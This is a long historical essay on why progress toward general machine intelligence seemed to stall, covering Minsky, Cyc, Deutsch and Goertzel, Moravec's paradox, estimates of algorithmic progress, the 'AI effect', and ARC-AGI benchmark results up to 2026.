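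After the symposium, Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, developed a series of exercises to show what a more general machine should be able to do. In the easiest, someone climbs a ladder to fetch a box from a high shelf. In later ones the ladder is in the wrong place, or too short, or has to be built from loose rungs. Asked why he is on the ladder, the climber should answer "to get the box". "To get to the top of the ladder" is true but doesn't explain why he wants to be up there. It would be easy to write a program for any one of these exercises, but that program would be nearly useless for the others.

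In *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2010 PBS interview, Minsky blamed the retreat on a "disease" that had spread through his profession: researchers each hoped to solve every problem with a single method, such as statistics, imitating evolution, or formal logic. He wanted a machine with 20 or 30 different methods and a kind of manager that identified the type of problem and chose among them. He also blamed the job market. Almost all of his early students had become professors, but after the 1970s almost none did, because the universities were full. Companies could also no longer afford projects that took ten years to pay off.

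The job market may explain why young researchers chose safe, narrow problems. It is a less convincing explanation for why AI failed, because funding returned in the 1980s and researchers still did not achieve general intelligence.

Later events also counted against Minsky's advice about methods. He told PBS that no machine he had heard of could answer a question that required knowing you can pull something with a string but not push it. Ordinary chatbots now answer that question and explain that the string would bend. Their developers got them to do this by applying one method, predicting text, on an ever larger scale, which is close to the magic bullet he warned against. He might have replied that developers now give these models search engines, calculators and other programs, and that the model selects which one to use for a problem. That resembles his manager, but the model learned most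 of the job from examples, and nobody designed the architecture he had in mind.

### Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

Doug Lenat thought machines mainly lacked knowledge. *The Voice of the Turtle* (2008), based on a light-hearted talk he gave at Stanford, lists his top ten reasons for AI's slow progress, but by then he had spent more than twenty years working on machines' lack of common sense. His database, Cyc, was the largest test so far of whether people can supply that knowledge by hand. According to the writer Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), when Lenat started Cyc in 1984 he expected that once his team had primed the "knowledge pump" with millions of facts and rules, the system would begin to learn by itself, by reading and running its own scientific experiments.

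Lenat (1995) gave examples of the statements his team typed in, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. He pointed out that even children's encyclopedias are unlikely to contain such statements, because every reader already knows them.

To find this unstated knowledge, the team looked at what writers leave out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. If "head" becomes "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The team would write down the missing fact as generally as possible (animals have heads) and add related facts, such as that an animal normally has only one head and keeps it for life.

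Cyc then combined these statements by logical deduction. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. Cyc has no rule about first steps and smiles, but it has these:

1. A daughter is one's child.
2. People love their children.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
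5. Happy people smile.

The program assumes that the person isn't smiling, combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and then rejects the assumption. These steps also serve as the program's explanation. The conclusion is only probable because each rule has exceptions.

A well-chosen rule can replace a huge number of facts. To record that no moose is a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing, Cyc would have needed around a hundred million separate statements. The team instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

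Building Cyc still took an enormous amount of work. In 1986 Lenat estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. He was right about the labour, which had reached 2,000 person-years by 2023. But according to Tsai's excerpt, Cyc contained about 30 million assertions, far more than the number of rules he had predicted, and cost $200 million. That works out to roughly 60 assertions per person per working day, at less than $7 each.

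The knowledge was also of little use without a fast way to reason with it. Cyc's logical language could express sentences about what one person wants another to believe, but general deduction in such a language is an exponential search. Lenat admitted in a footnote that the general theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. The useful work came from specialised reasoning programs, such as one for quadratic equations and another for balancing chemical equations, which grew in number from 20 in 1989 to over 1,100. Cyc had therefore become something like the collection of methods that Minsky recommended, with far more than 30 of them.

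MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat considered Cyc ready for commercial use. But Cyc never began to learn by reading, and Lenat and Marcus still listed understanding ordinary language as an unsolved problem in 2023. Liu, in *Cyc*, concluded that there was no evidence of general intelligence, and blamed the company's secrecy for making matters worse. Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use it. Outsiders could rarely check Cyc's results, which is part of the problem with treating it as an experiment.

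Cyc is strong evidence against typing in common sense by hand. It is much weaker evidence that knowledge wasn't the missing ingredient, because language models later acquired a great deal of it and became far more general than Cyc. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argued that someone still has to do what Lenat attempted, by some other method. His joint paper with Lenat gave examples of what was still missing. In one, ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies.

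Chatbots rarely make that mistake now. Lenat was probably right that few texts state these facts outright, but he seems to have underestimated how much a machine could infer from texts whose writers took them for granted. A model that has to predict the next word after "while its" does better if it has learned something about horses and barns. Lenat's staff used the same kind of clue, but worked through one sentence at a time. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens in training, perhaps a thousand times the length of Cyc's 30 million assertions, counting each as ten words.

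### Deutsch's single missing idea and Goertzel's reply

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch claimed that research on general machine intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years. He wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming such a machine than Alan Turing would have been. He was sure it could be done, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain.

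According to Deutsch, people are the only known things that can create new explanations. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that we create knowledge by guessing and then looking for errors in our guesses, rather than by deriving it from experience. Deutsch therefore thought it futile to build machines that turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. He argued that programmers couldn't begin to specify what a general intelligence has to do until they had a theory of how anyone creates knowledge, and he considered finding that theory a problem for philosophy.

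He also thought the answer might be simple. People can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed to do it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He found it plausible that "just a single idea" was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

The DNA argument does put a limit on how complicated the difference can be. The two genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters. At two bits each, that is about nine megabytes, and most of the differences probably have nothing to do with the brain. But the argument doesn't show that the difference is an idea. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and instructions to grow more of the same tissue would take up very little DNA, so someone who thinks the missing ingredient was computing power could cite the same evidence. The argument also leaves out the abilities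 that people share with apes. Our ancestors could already see, move, remember and learn before they evolved whatever makes us different, while a programmer has to start without any of those abilities.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", answered within days in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that nobody had built such a system, but he blamed weak hardware, very little funding for work on general intelligence, and the difficulty of integration rather than the lack of a philosophical breakthrough. The brain combines many structures that evolved to work together, whereas separate groups of researchers had developed the parts of AI on different principles and for different tasks. Nobody had yet fitted them together so that each helped the others.

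Goertzel's explanation at least allows for partial progress. On Deutsch's view, a field that lacks one essential idea shows no progress until someone thinks of it, so sixty years without a result look the same whether the idea is a year or a century away. Deutsch's claim of no progress also depends on counting only the ability to create explanations and rejecting tests of outward behaviour.

Deutsch published his essay in October 2012, just as deep learning began to win image-recognition contests. The machines that followed learn from examples and rewards, the approach he compared to curing infections by balancing the bodily humours. If they count as progress towards general intelligence, he was wrong about what blocked it, but if they lack the creativity he had in mind and so don't count, his diagnosis is still untested. Goertzel was clearly right that hardware and money mattered. Integration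 mattered less than he expected, since one kind of network now handles text, images and sound after training on all of them.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec pointed out that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. This observation, later called Moravec's paradox, helps explain the early optimism. Researchers saw programs prove theorems and play board games, assumed the hardest part was over, and expected seeing and walking to be comparatively easy.

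Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. Natural selection therefore built efficient machinery for these tasks, and much of the brain is devoted to them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it hard because they are not very good at it, so a machine needs relatively little to match them.

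The explanation also accounts for the shortage of ideas. We have no conscious access to the older skills, so a programmer can describe how he does long division but not how he recognises a helmet. Both McCarthy's complaint and Moravec's follow from the explanation. Designers didn't understand vision because it is unconscious, and their computers were too slow for it because the brain uses so much computation to see.

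Evolutionary age is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. Human language is far younger than vision, yet computers handled it badly for decades. The paradox also depends partly on which examples people choose. They seldom remark on tasks that were hard for both people and early computers, such as writing a great novel, or easy for both, such as detecting whether a light is on. Recognising objects in photographs was a typical example of a task that was easy for people but not for machines. Large neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures made it possible in the 2010s, although much ordinary physical work is still difficult for robots.

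### New methods with old resources

If McCarthy was right, at least some modern programs should do well on old computers. This is easiest to check in chess. *Measuring hardware overhang*, the 2020 study of how much chess algorithms had improved, estimated that the modern program Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. IBM needed a special supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

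So better ideas alone could have produced a world-class chess program on an ordinary computer several years early. But those ideas would have been hard to find in 1994, because finding them took a great deal of computing. Stockfish's developers test small changes by having versions of the program play each other many thousands of times on computers lent by volunteers, and keep the changes that make it win slightly more often.

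In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, ran a similar experiment by rebuilding a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

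His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%. He then added methods that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989, including a better measure of error, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, slightly shifted copies of the training images, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. These cut the errors to 32, or 1.6%, with the same original images and about the same amount of computing to read each digit. When he also used about seven times as many training images, the error rate fell to about 1.25%. That is only about seven fewer misread digits, so the last improvement could be partly luck.

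LeCun could therefore have cut his errors by about 60% in 1989 if he had known what Karpathy knew. But the improved network needed about 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so the Sun workstation would have taken about ten days to train it instead of three. That was practical for one run, but choosing the right combination of methods takes many runs, and thirty would have taken most of a year.

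The reverse experiment is to run an old method on a new machine. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and two colleagues reported an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which was a record at the time. They used a plain layered network and the training method of the 1980s, which adjusts each parameter according to how much it contributed to the error. They also used a larger network, more distorted training images and graphics cards, which suggests that for this task the old method had mostly needed a faster computer.

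### How fast algorithms have improved

Katja Grace compared the two causes over longer periods in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She examined programs for logical puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, simulating physics, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. The algorithmic gains mostly came in small steps and formed fairly smooth curves over the years.

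Individual problems can differ greatly from the averages. In 2010 the American president's science advisers reported an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who estimated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. People remember this single example because it is extreme. Grace's sample is also limited to fields that kept good records, usually those with a clear measure of success, which general intelligence lacked.

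Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in neural networks by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, which won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated faster progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from more than 200 test results that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that it was falling about fourfold a year. He had access to unpublished results but gave no calculation.

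The table gives each rate as the factor by which the required computing falls in a year.

| Estimate | Task | Period | Yearly factor | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 2.5 (range 1.4–8) | 9 months (4–25) |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (range 1.8–5.3) | 8 months (5–14) |
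| Amodei | Leading language models | about 2025 | 4 (a guess) | 6 months |

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the reduction in required computation over eleven years ranges from about 700-fold to almost 90 million-fold. Better algorithms certainly helped, but the range is too wide to say precisely how much.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the savings came from. They started from an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from small modern language models and measured how much more computing the models needed. Together, these innovations had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. From other studies, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested saved less than another factor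 of ten. That puts the total gain in efficiency at less than a factor of 100, or at most 52% a year.

Most of the missing savings seem to appear only in large models. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, compares all the tokens in a passage with each other at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the loss fell faster with extra computing in Transformers than in LSTMs.

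A small difference in slope can matter a lot. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as *C*^(−α) with the old method and *C*^(−β) with the new one, where *C* is the training compute and β is larger than α. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new method's saving grows as

saving ∝ *C*^(1 − α/β)

where *C* is what the old method would have needed. If β is 25% larger than α, the exponent is 0.2, so the saving becomes ten times larger with every 100,000-fold increase in computing. A researcher with a small computer might see no advantage at all.

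Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and could explain a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the change to Transformers. That leaves a factor of about three unexplained, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate. Their conclusion rests on extrapolating from fairly small models to very large ones, so the exact figure is doubtful. But if they are broadly right, people working with small models saw much slower algorithmic progress than the table suggests.

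### Why the two causes cannot be added

People often ask how much of AI's progress came from hardware and how much from ideas. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by the same factor on every machine, one could answer simply by counting the doublings from each cause and adding them up.

Suppose instead that a new computer is 1,000 times faster than the old one, and that a new algorithm doubles efficiency on the old computer but improves it 50-fold on the new one. Together they give a 50,000-fold improvement, or 15.6 doublings. If researchers adopt the algorithm first, it appears to contribute one doubling, or 6% of the progress. If they buy the computer first, the same algorithm appears to contribute 5.6 doublings, or 36%. Ho and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem by averaging over the possible orders, which would give 21% here. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but no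 measurement could show that 21% is the true share.

Computing also helps researchers find ideas. Stockfish's developers needed millions of test games, and neural-network researchers choose between methods by training models with each. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that keep improving with more computation, such as search and learning, win in the long run, and that researchers repeatedly wasted time building in human knowledge. Cyc fits this argument well. But someone still had to invent methods that could use the computation, and people had known the basic training method for neural networks since the 1980s without knowing how well it would work in very large ones.

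The same difficulty affects McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s. Google's researchers estimated that training the larger translation model in their 2017 paper took 2.3 × 10^19 operations. Even if McCarthy had had the design in 1977, a machine doing a million operations a second would have needed about 730,000 years to train it. He could have answered that there must be a far more efficient method, since a child learns to speak from perhaps 100 million words, a tiny fraction of the text used to train language models. But learning from less text does not necessarily take less computing. If Moravec's estimate for the brain is right, a child performs the equivalent of about 4 × 10^22 instructions by the age of thirteen, which would take a 1-MIPS computer more than a billion years.

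## How the definition of artificial intelligence moved

People who blame slow computers or missing ideas assume that machine intelligence made little progress. Some AI researchers think progress looked small partly because of how people judged it. They complain that people treat a task as a sign of intelligence only until a machine can do it, so AI never gets credit for its successes. Researchers call this tendency the AI effect.

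The best-known description comes from the historian Pamela McCorduck. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes her as saying that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a "chorus of critics" answered that it wasn't thinking. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it "stops being magical" and people call it just a computation.

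People usually quote Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected this in *CV*, a page on his website, writing that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in about 1970. He was describing people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

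The misquotation is about a research field and is fairly harmless, since researchers in any field work on unsolved problems. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence, and if it were adopted as a definition, machines could never count as intelligent, however much they could do.

Turing expected the opposite. According to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, he predicted in 1950 that within fifty years the public would have no qualms about saying that computers think. Before the fifty years were up, users of ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, became attached to it and credited it with feelings. Krašovec argues that people overrated machines this way while the machines were weak, and began to deny their intelligence as they improved. He offers no measurements, and both attitudes seem to coexist today, as some people confide in chatbots and others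 dismiss them as autocomplete.

### From sign of intelligence to routine software

Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

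After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said the machine could play without deep thought, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A free program on a phone now plays better than any human champion, and hardly anybody regards it as a step towards a thinking machine.

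Reading text also stopped counting as artificial intelligence, but the change drew less attention. Recognising letters was one of the first problems in AI, and in 1959 Oliver Selfridge, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, published a well-known design for solving it. In 1982 Hofstadter argued that a program would need full-scale artificial intelligence to handle the shapes of letters as flexibly as people do. By 1998 a system developed from LeCun's postcode reader was processing several million bank cheques a day.

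In the 2000s, people could still read distorted text much better than machines, so websites used it to keep automated programs out. These tests were called CAPTCHAs, an acronym that includes the words "Turing test". In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and it started replacing the tests with other checks. Phones now copy text from photographs, and most owners probably think of this as a camera feature.

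Reading is a better example of unfair treatment than chess. Hofstadter had a reason to change his mind about chess, because a machine had succeeded at chess without the general intelligence he expected it to need. Nobody made a comparable discovery about reading. Machine reading became cheap and reliable, although Hofstadter could fairly say that recognising a letter is less than he had asked for.

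### What people do after reading about AI

In 2023 two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, published experiments on whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. Their interest began when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed conversations about such milestones kept drifting to what AI still couldn't do.

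Researchers drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten, which they considered distinctively human, included having beliefs, a sense of humour, morality, love and relationships. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the difference was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

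In the main test, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings.

Santoro and Monin ran four such experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total. One tested whether the effect came from thinking about any non-human thing in human terms, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

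The researchers had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but participants who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as the others did. This result fits poorly with McCorduck's account, which describes such a downgrade. The researchers asked what makes someone human, which is a different question from whether a machine is intelligent. Someone can decide that love matters more to being human than they had thought without considering a chess program any less intelligent.

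The results support Tesler's guess about the motive, since people seem to look for something that sets them apart from machines. But they don't show that people discount AI's achievements. Santoro and Monin collected their data shortly before ChatGPT became widely known, and have wondered whether people who use such tools every day would still react the same way.

### Bookkeeping error or correction

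Suppose that in 1960 people listed ten tasks that needed intelligence, and that by 2010 machines could do six of them. If critics remove each task from the list once a machine masters it, the score in 2010 is zero out of four instead of six out of ten, and the field seems to have achieved nothing in fifty years. On this reading of the AI effect, part of the supposed stagnation comes from failing to count the tasks that machines have mastered.

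On the other reading, the six tasks were poor proxies for intelligence and people were right to drop them. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the best case for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He points out that nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the same ability to learn would have let them become good at many other things. We can therefore safely infer general intelligence from good chess in a person, but not in a machine whose designers put the skill in. According to Chollet, people who complain of the AI effect confuse the process of intelligence, which took place in the designers, with its product, the chess program.

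Chollet is right about chess. The belief that it needs general intelligence was a prediction about machines, and Deep Blue refuted it. The example of the ten tasks doesn't specify whether one machine did all six. A person who had mastered six of the tasks could probably learn a seventh, but six separate programs could not, so their score measures how much the field achieved and is weak evidence of how general any machine had become. The bookkeeping complaint is therefore a fair defence of AI as a field, but a weaker response to the claim that *general* machine intelligence stagnated.

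But "poor proxy" can also be an excuse. Monin told Simmons that people dismissed each new advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching". That objection is worth little unless the critic names something pattern matching could not do before a machine does it. At least one critic did object in advance, although Krašovec says they never do. In 2019, Chollet called the Turing test a red herring because it leaves the decision to unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. Six years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, held five-minute text conversations in which judges had to pick the human out of a pair. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, 73% of the time.

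Even people who dislike the habit of dismissing old programs can be tempted to do it. Krašovec, who is one of them, calls early AI unintelligent because it only applied preset rules, and reserves the word "intelligent" for deep learning. McCorduck's critics said something very similar about checkers.

### "AI" grows and "AGI" appears

Companies were widening the meaning of "AI" while critics were narrowing that of "intelligence". Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" was marketing from its first use, in the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name that would tie together several unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, a neighbouring field.

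The term "AI" then lost commercial appeal and later regained it. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that many ordinary products already used AI, but that people stopped calling it AI once it was useful and common enough. A decade later the label attracted investors. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies described as AI start-ups and found no evidence that AI mattered to the products of about 40% of them. In 2024 American regulators fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. So counting the products labelled as AI is no better a measure of progress than counting the tasks that critics still accept as signs of intelligence.

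Researchers who still wanted to build a general machine needed another name. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, in a paper about future weapons. He defined it as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. The term didn't catch on at first. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of essays, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the same phrase. The book came out in 2007, and an annual conference on AGI began in 2008.

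The new name, "artificial general intelligence", is some evidence for Minsky's complaint that most of the field had given up on the original goal. Nobody would have needed to add "general" if "AI" had still meant a general thinking machine.

"AGI" soon had several meanings too. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a very good narrow product, or build a general machine and fail to make money from it.

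### A definition fixed in advance

One way to avoid arguments about moving goalposts is to write down a definition and a test, then wait. Chollet did this in 2019. He argued that skill alone can't measure intelligence, because a developer can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

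intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

where the difficulty of generalising is how far the task differs from anything the system has met before. If two players reach the same standard at Go, one after a few thousand games and the other after thirty million, the first is the more intelligent by this measure. Chollet's full version expresses these quantities as lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate them for a real system.

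So he also published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, and every one is different, so memorising the answers to old tasks should not help.

For almost five years, machines made slow progress on it. The best entry in a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. By June 2024 the best score was 34%, while most people could solve 84%, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop then launched a competition called ARC Prize, with more than a million dollars in prizes. They wrote that "AGI progress has stalled" and "new ideas are needed," and predicted that making language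 models larger would not enable them to learn new skills (ARC Prize, 2024).

Language models had improved enormously on most other tests between 2020 and 2024, so the announcement implied that those tests measured the wrong thing. The stall on this test ended almost immediately. ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) reported a best score of 46% in September. That December, a version of OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing.

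This partly vindicated the announcement. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test, says that language models without such reasoning still do poorly on the first version, and it treats reasoning at the time of the test as the new idea that had been missing. But this reasoning took only six months to arrive, and the same companies built it on the same kind of model.

The organisers have since replaced the test twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but needed longer reasoning, and took people about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and how to win.

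| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024 | Best system | 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3, heavy computing | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
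| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The Opus 5 scores come from the foundation's July 2026 page *Claude Opus 5*, and Google announced the Gemini score. The rows are not all comparable, because competition entries are tested on a different hidden set and use far less computing power than commercial models.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero because the organisers design each version around tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, not because progress had reversed. They call what they are measuring, the remaining difference between AI and people, "definitionally a moving target". How long each version lasted is more informative. AI systems took about five years to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the threshold for the main prize. They came within half a point of that threshold on ARC-AGI-2 in eleven months,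 and reached 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. These results are evidence against stagnation, although more people were working on the later versions, with far more money.

Some of these scores probably overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which is the "buying" of skill that Chollet had warned about. The foundation has some evidence that this happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the standard numbering of the puzzle colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy have differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.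 Accuracy alone therefore leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to measure.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of efficiency, the number of actions a machine needs compared with a person. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above the human standard. A machine that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth one fifteenth of the total.

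This makes low scores hard to interpret. A machine that finished every level but took three times as many actions as a person would score only 11%. One that finished only the first level in four of the 55 games, as efficiently as a person, would score about 0.5%, which was the score at launch. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

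Results also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official harness was limiting the performance of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

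When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes down. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score.

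Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. The right figure for comparing one company's model with another's is 62.7%, but there is a good argument for using 99.9% to compare a machine with a person, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

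In the spring, the foundation said its official leaderboard would not use a harness, because a future general intelligence should not need "task-specific external handholding". It has since changed this policy slightly and now reports both results. The change does not contradict the original principle, because OpenAI's memory features aren't specific to these games. But the foundation had to decide again what counts as part of the machine, even though the test was written down in advance.

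At its highest reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median among people who finished the level. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two completed it, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that an average person would solve them all.

Astra did worse by other measures of efficiency. Its run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The score also counts only experience inside the game, whereas Chollet's definition includes what a player brings to the game, and a model has already been trained on far more text and pictures than a person could take in over a lifetime.

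Despite the result, the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", explaining that the games are small and follow fixed rules, while real problems are open-ended. It had taken the same position at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It still considers Astra a step change and is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

### Which criteria would let the gap close

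Chollet's critics doubt that one kind of puzzle can stand for intelligence in general. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 discussion of his paper, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a sign of intelligence, but not that it is all of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his approach may be too strict, because it could measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them.

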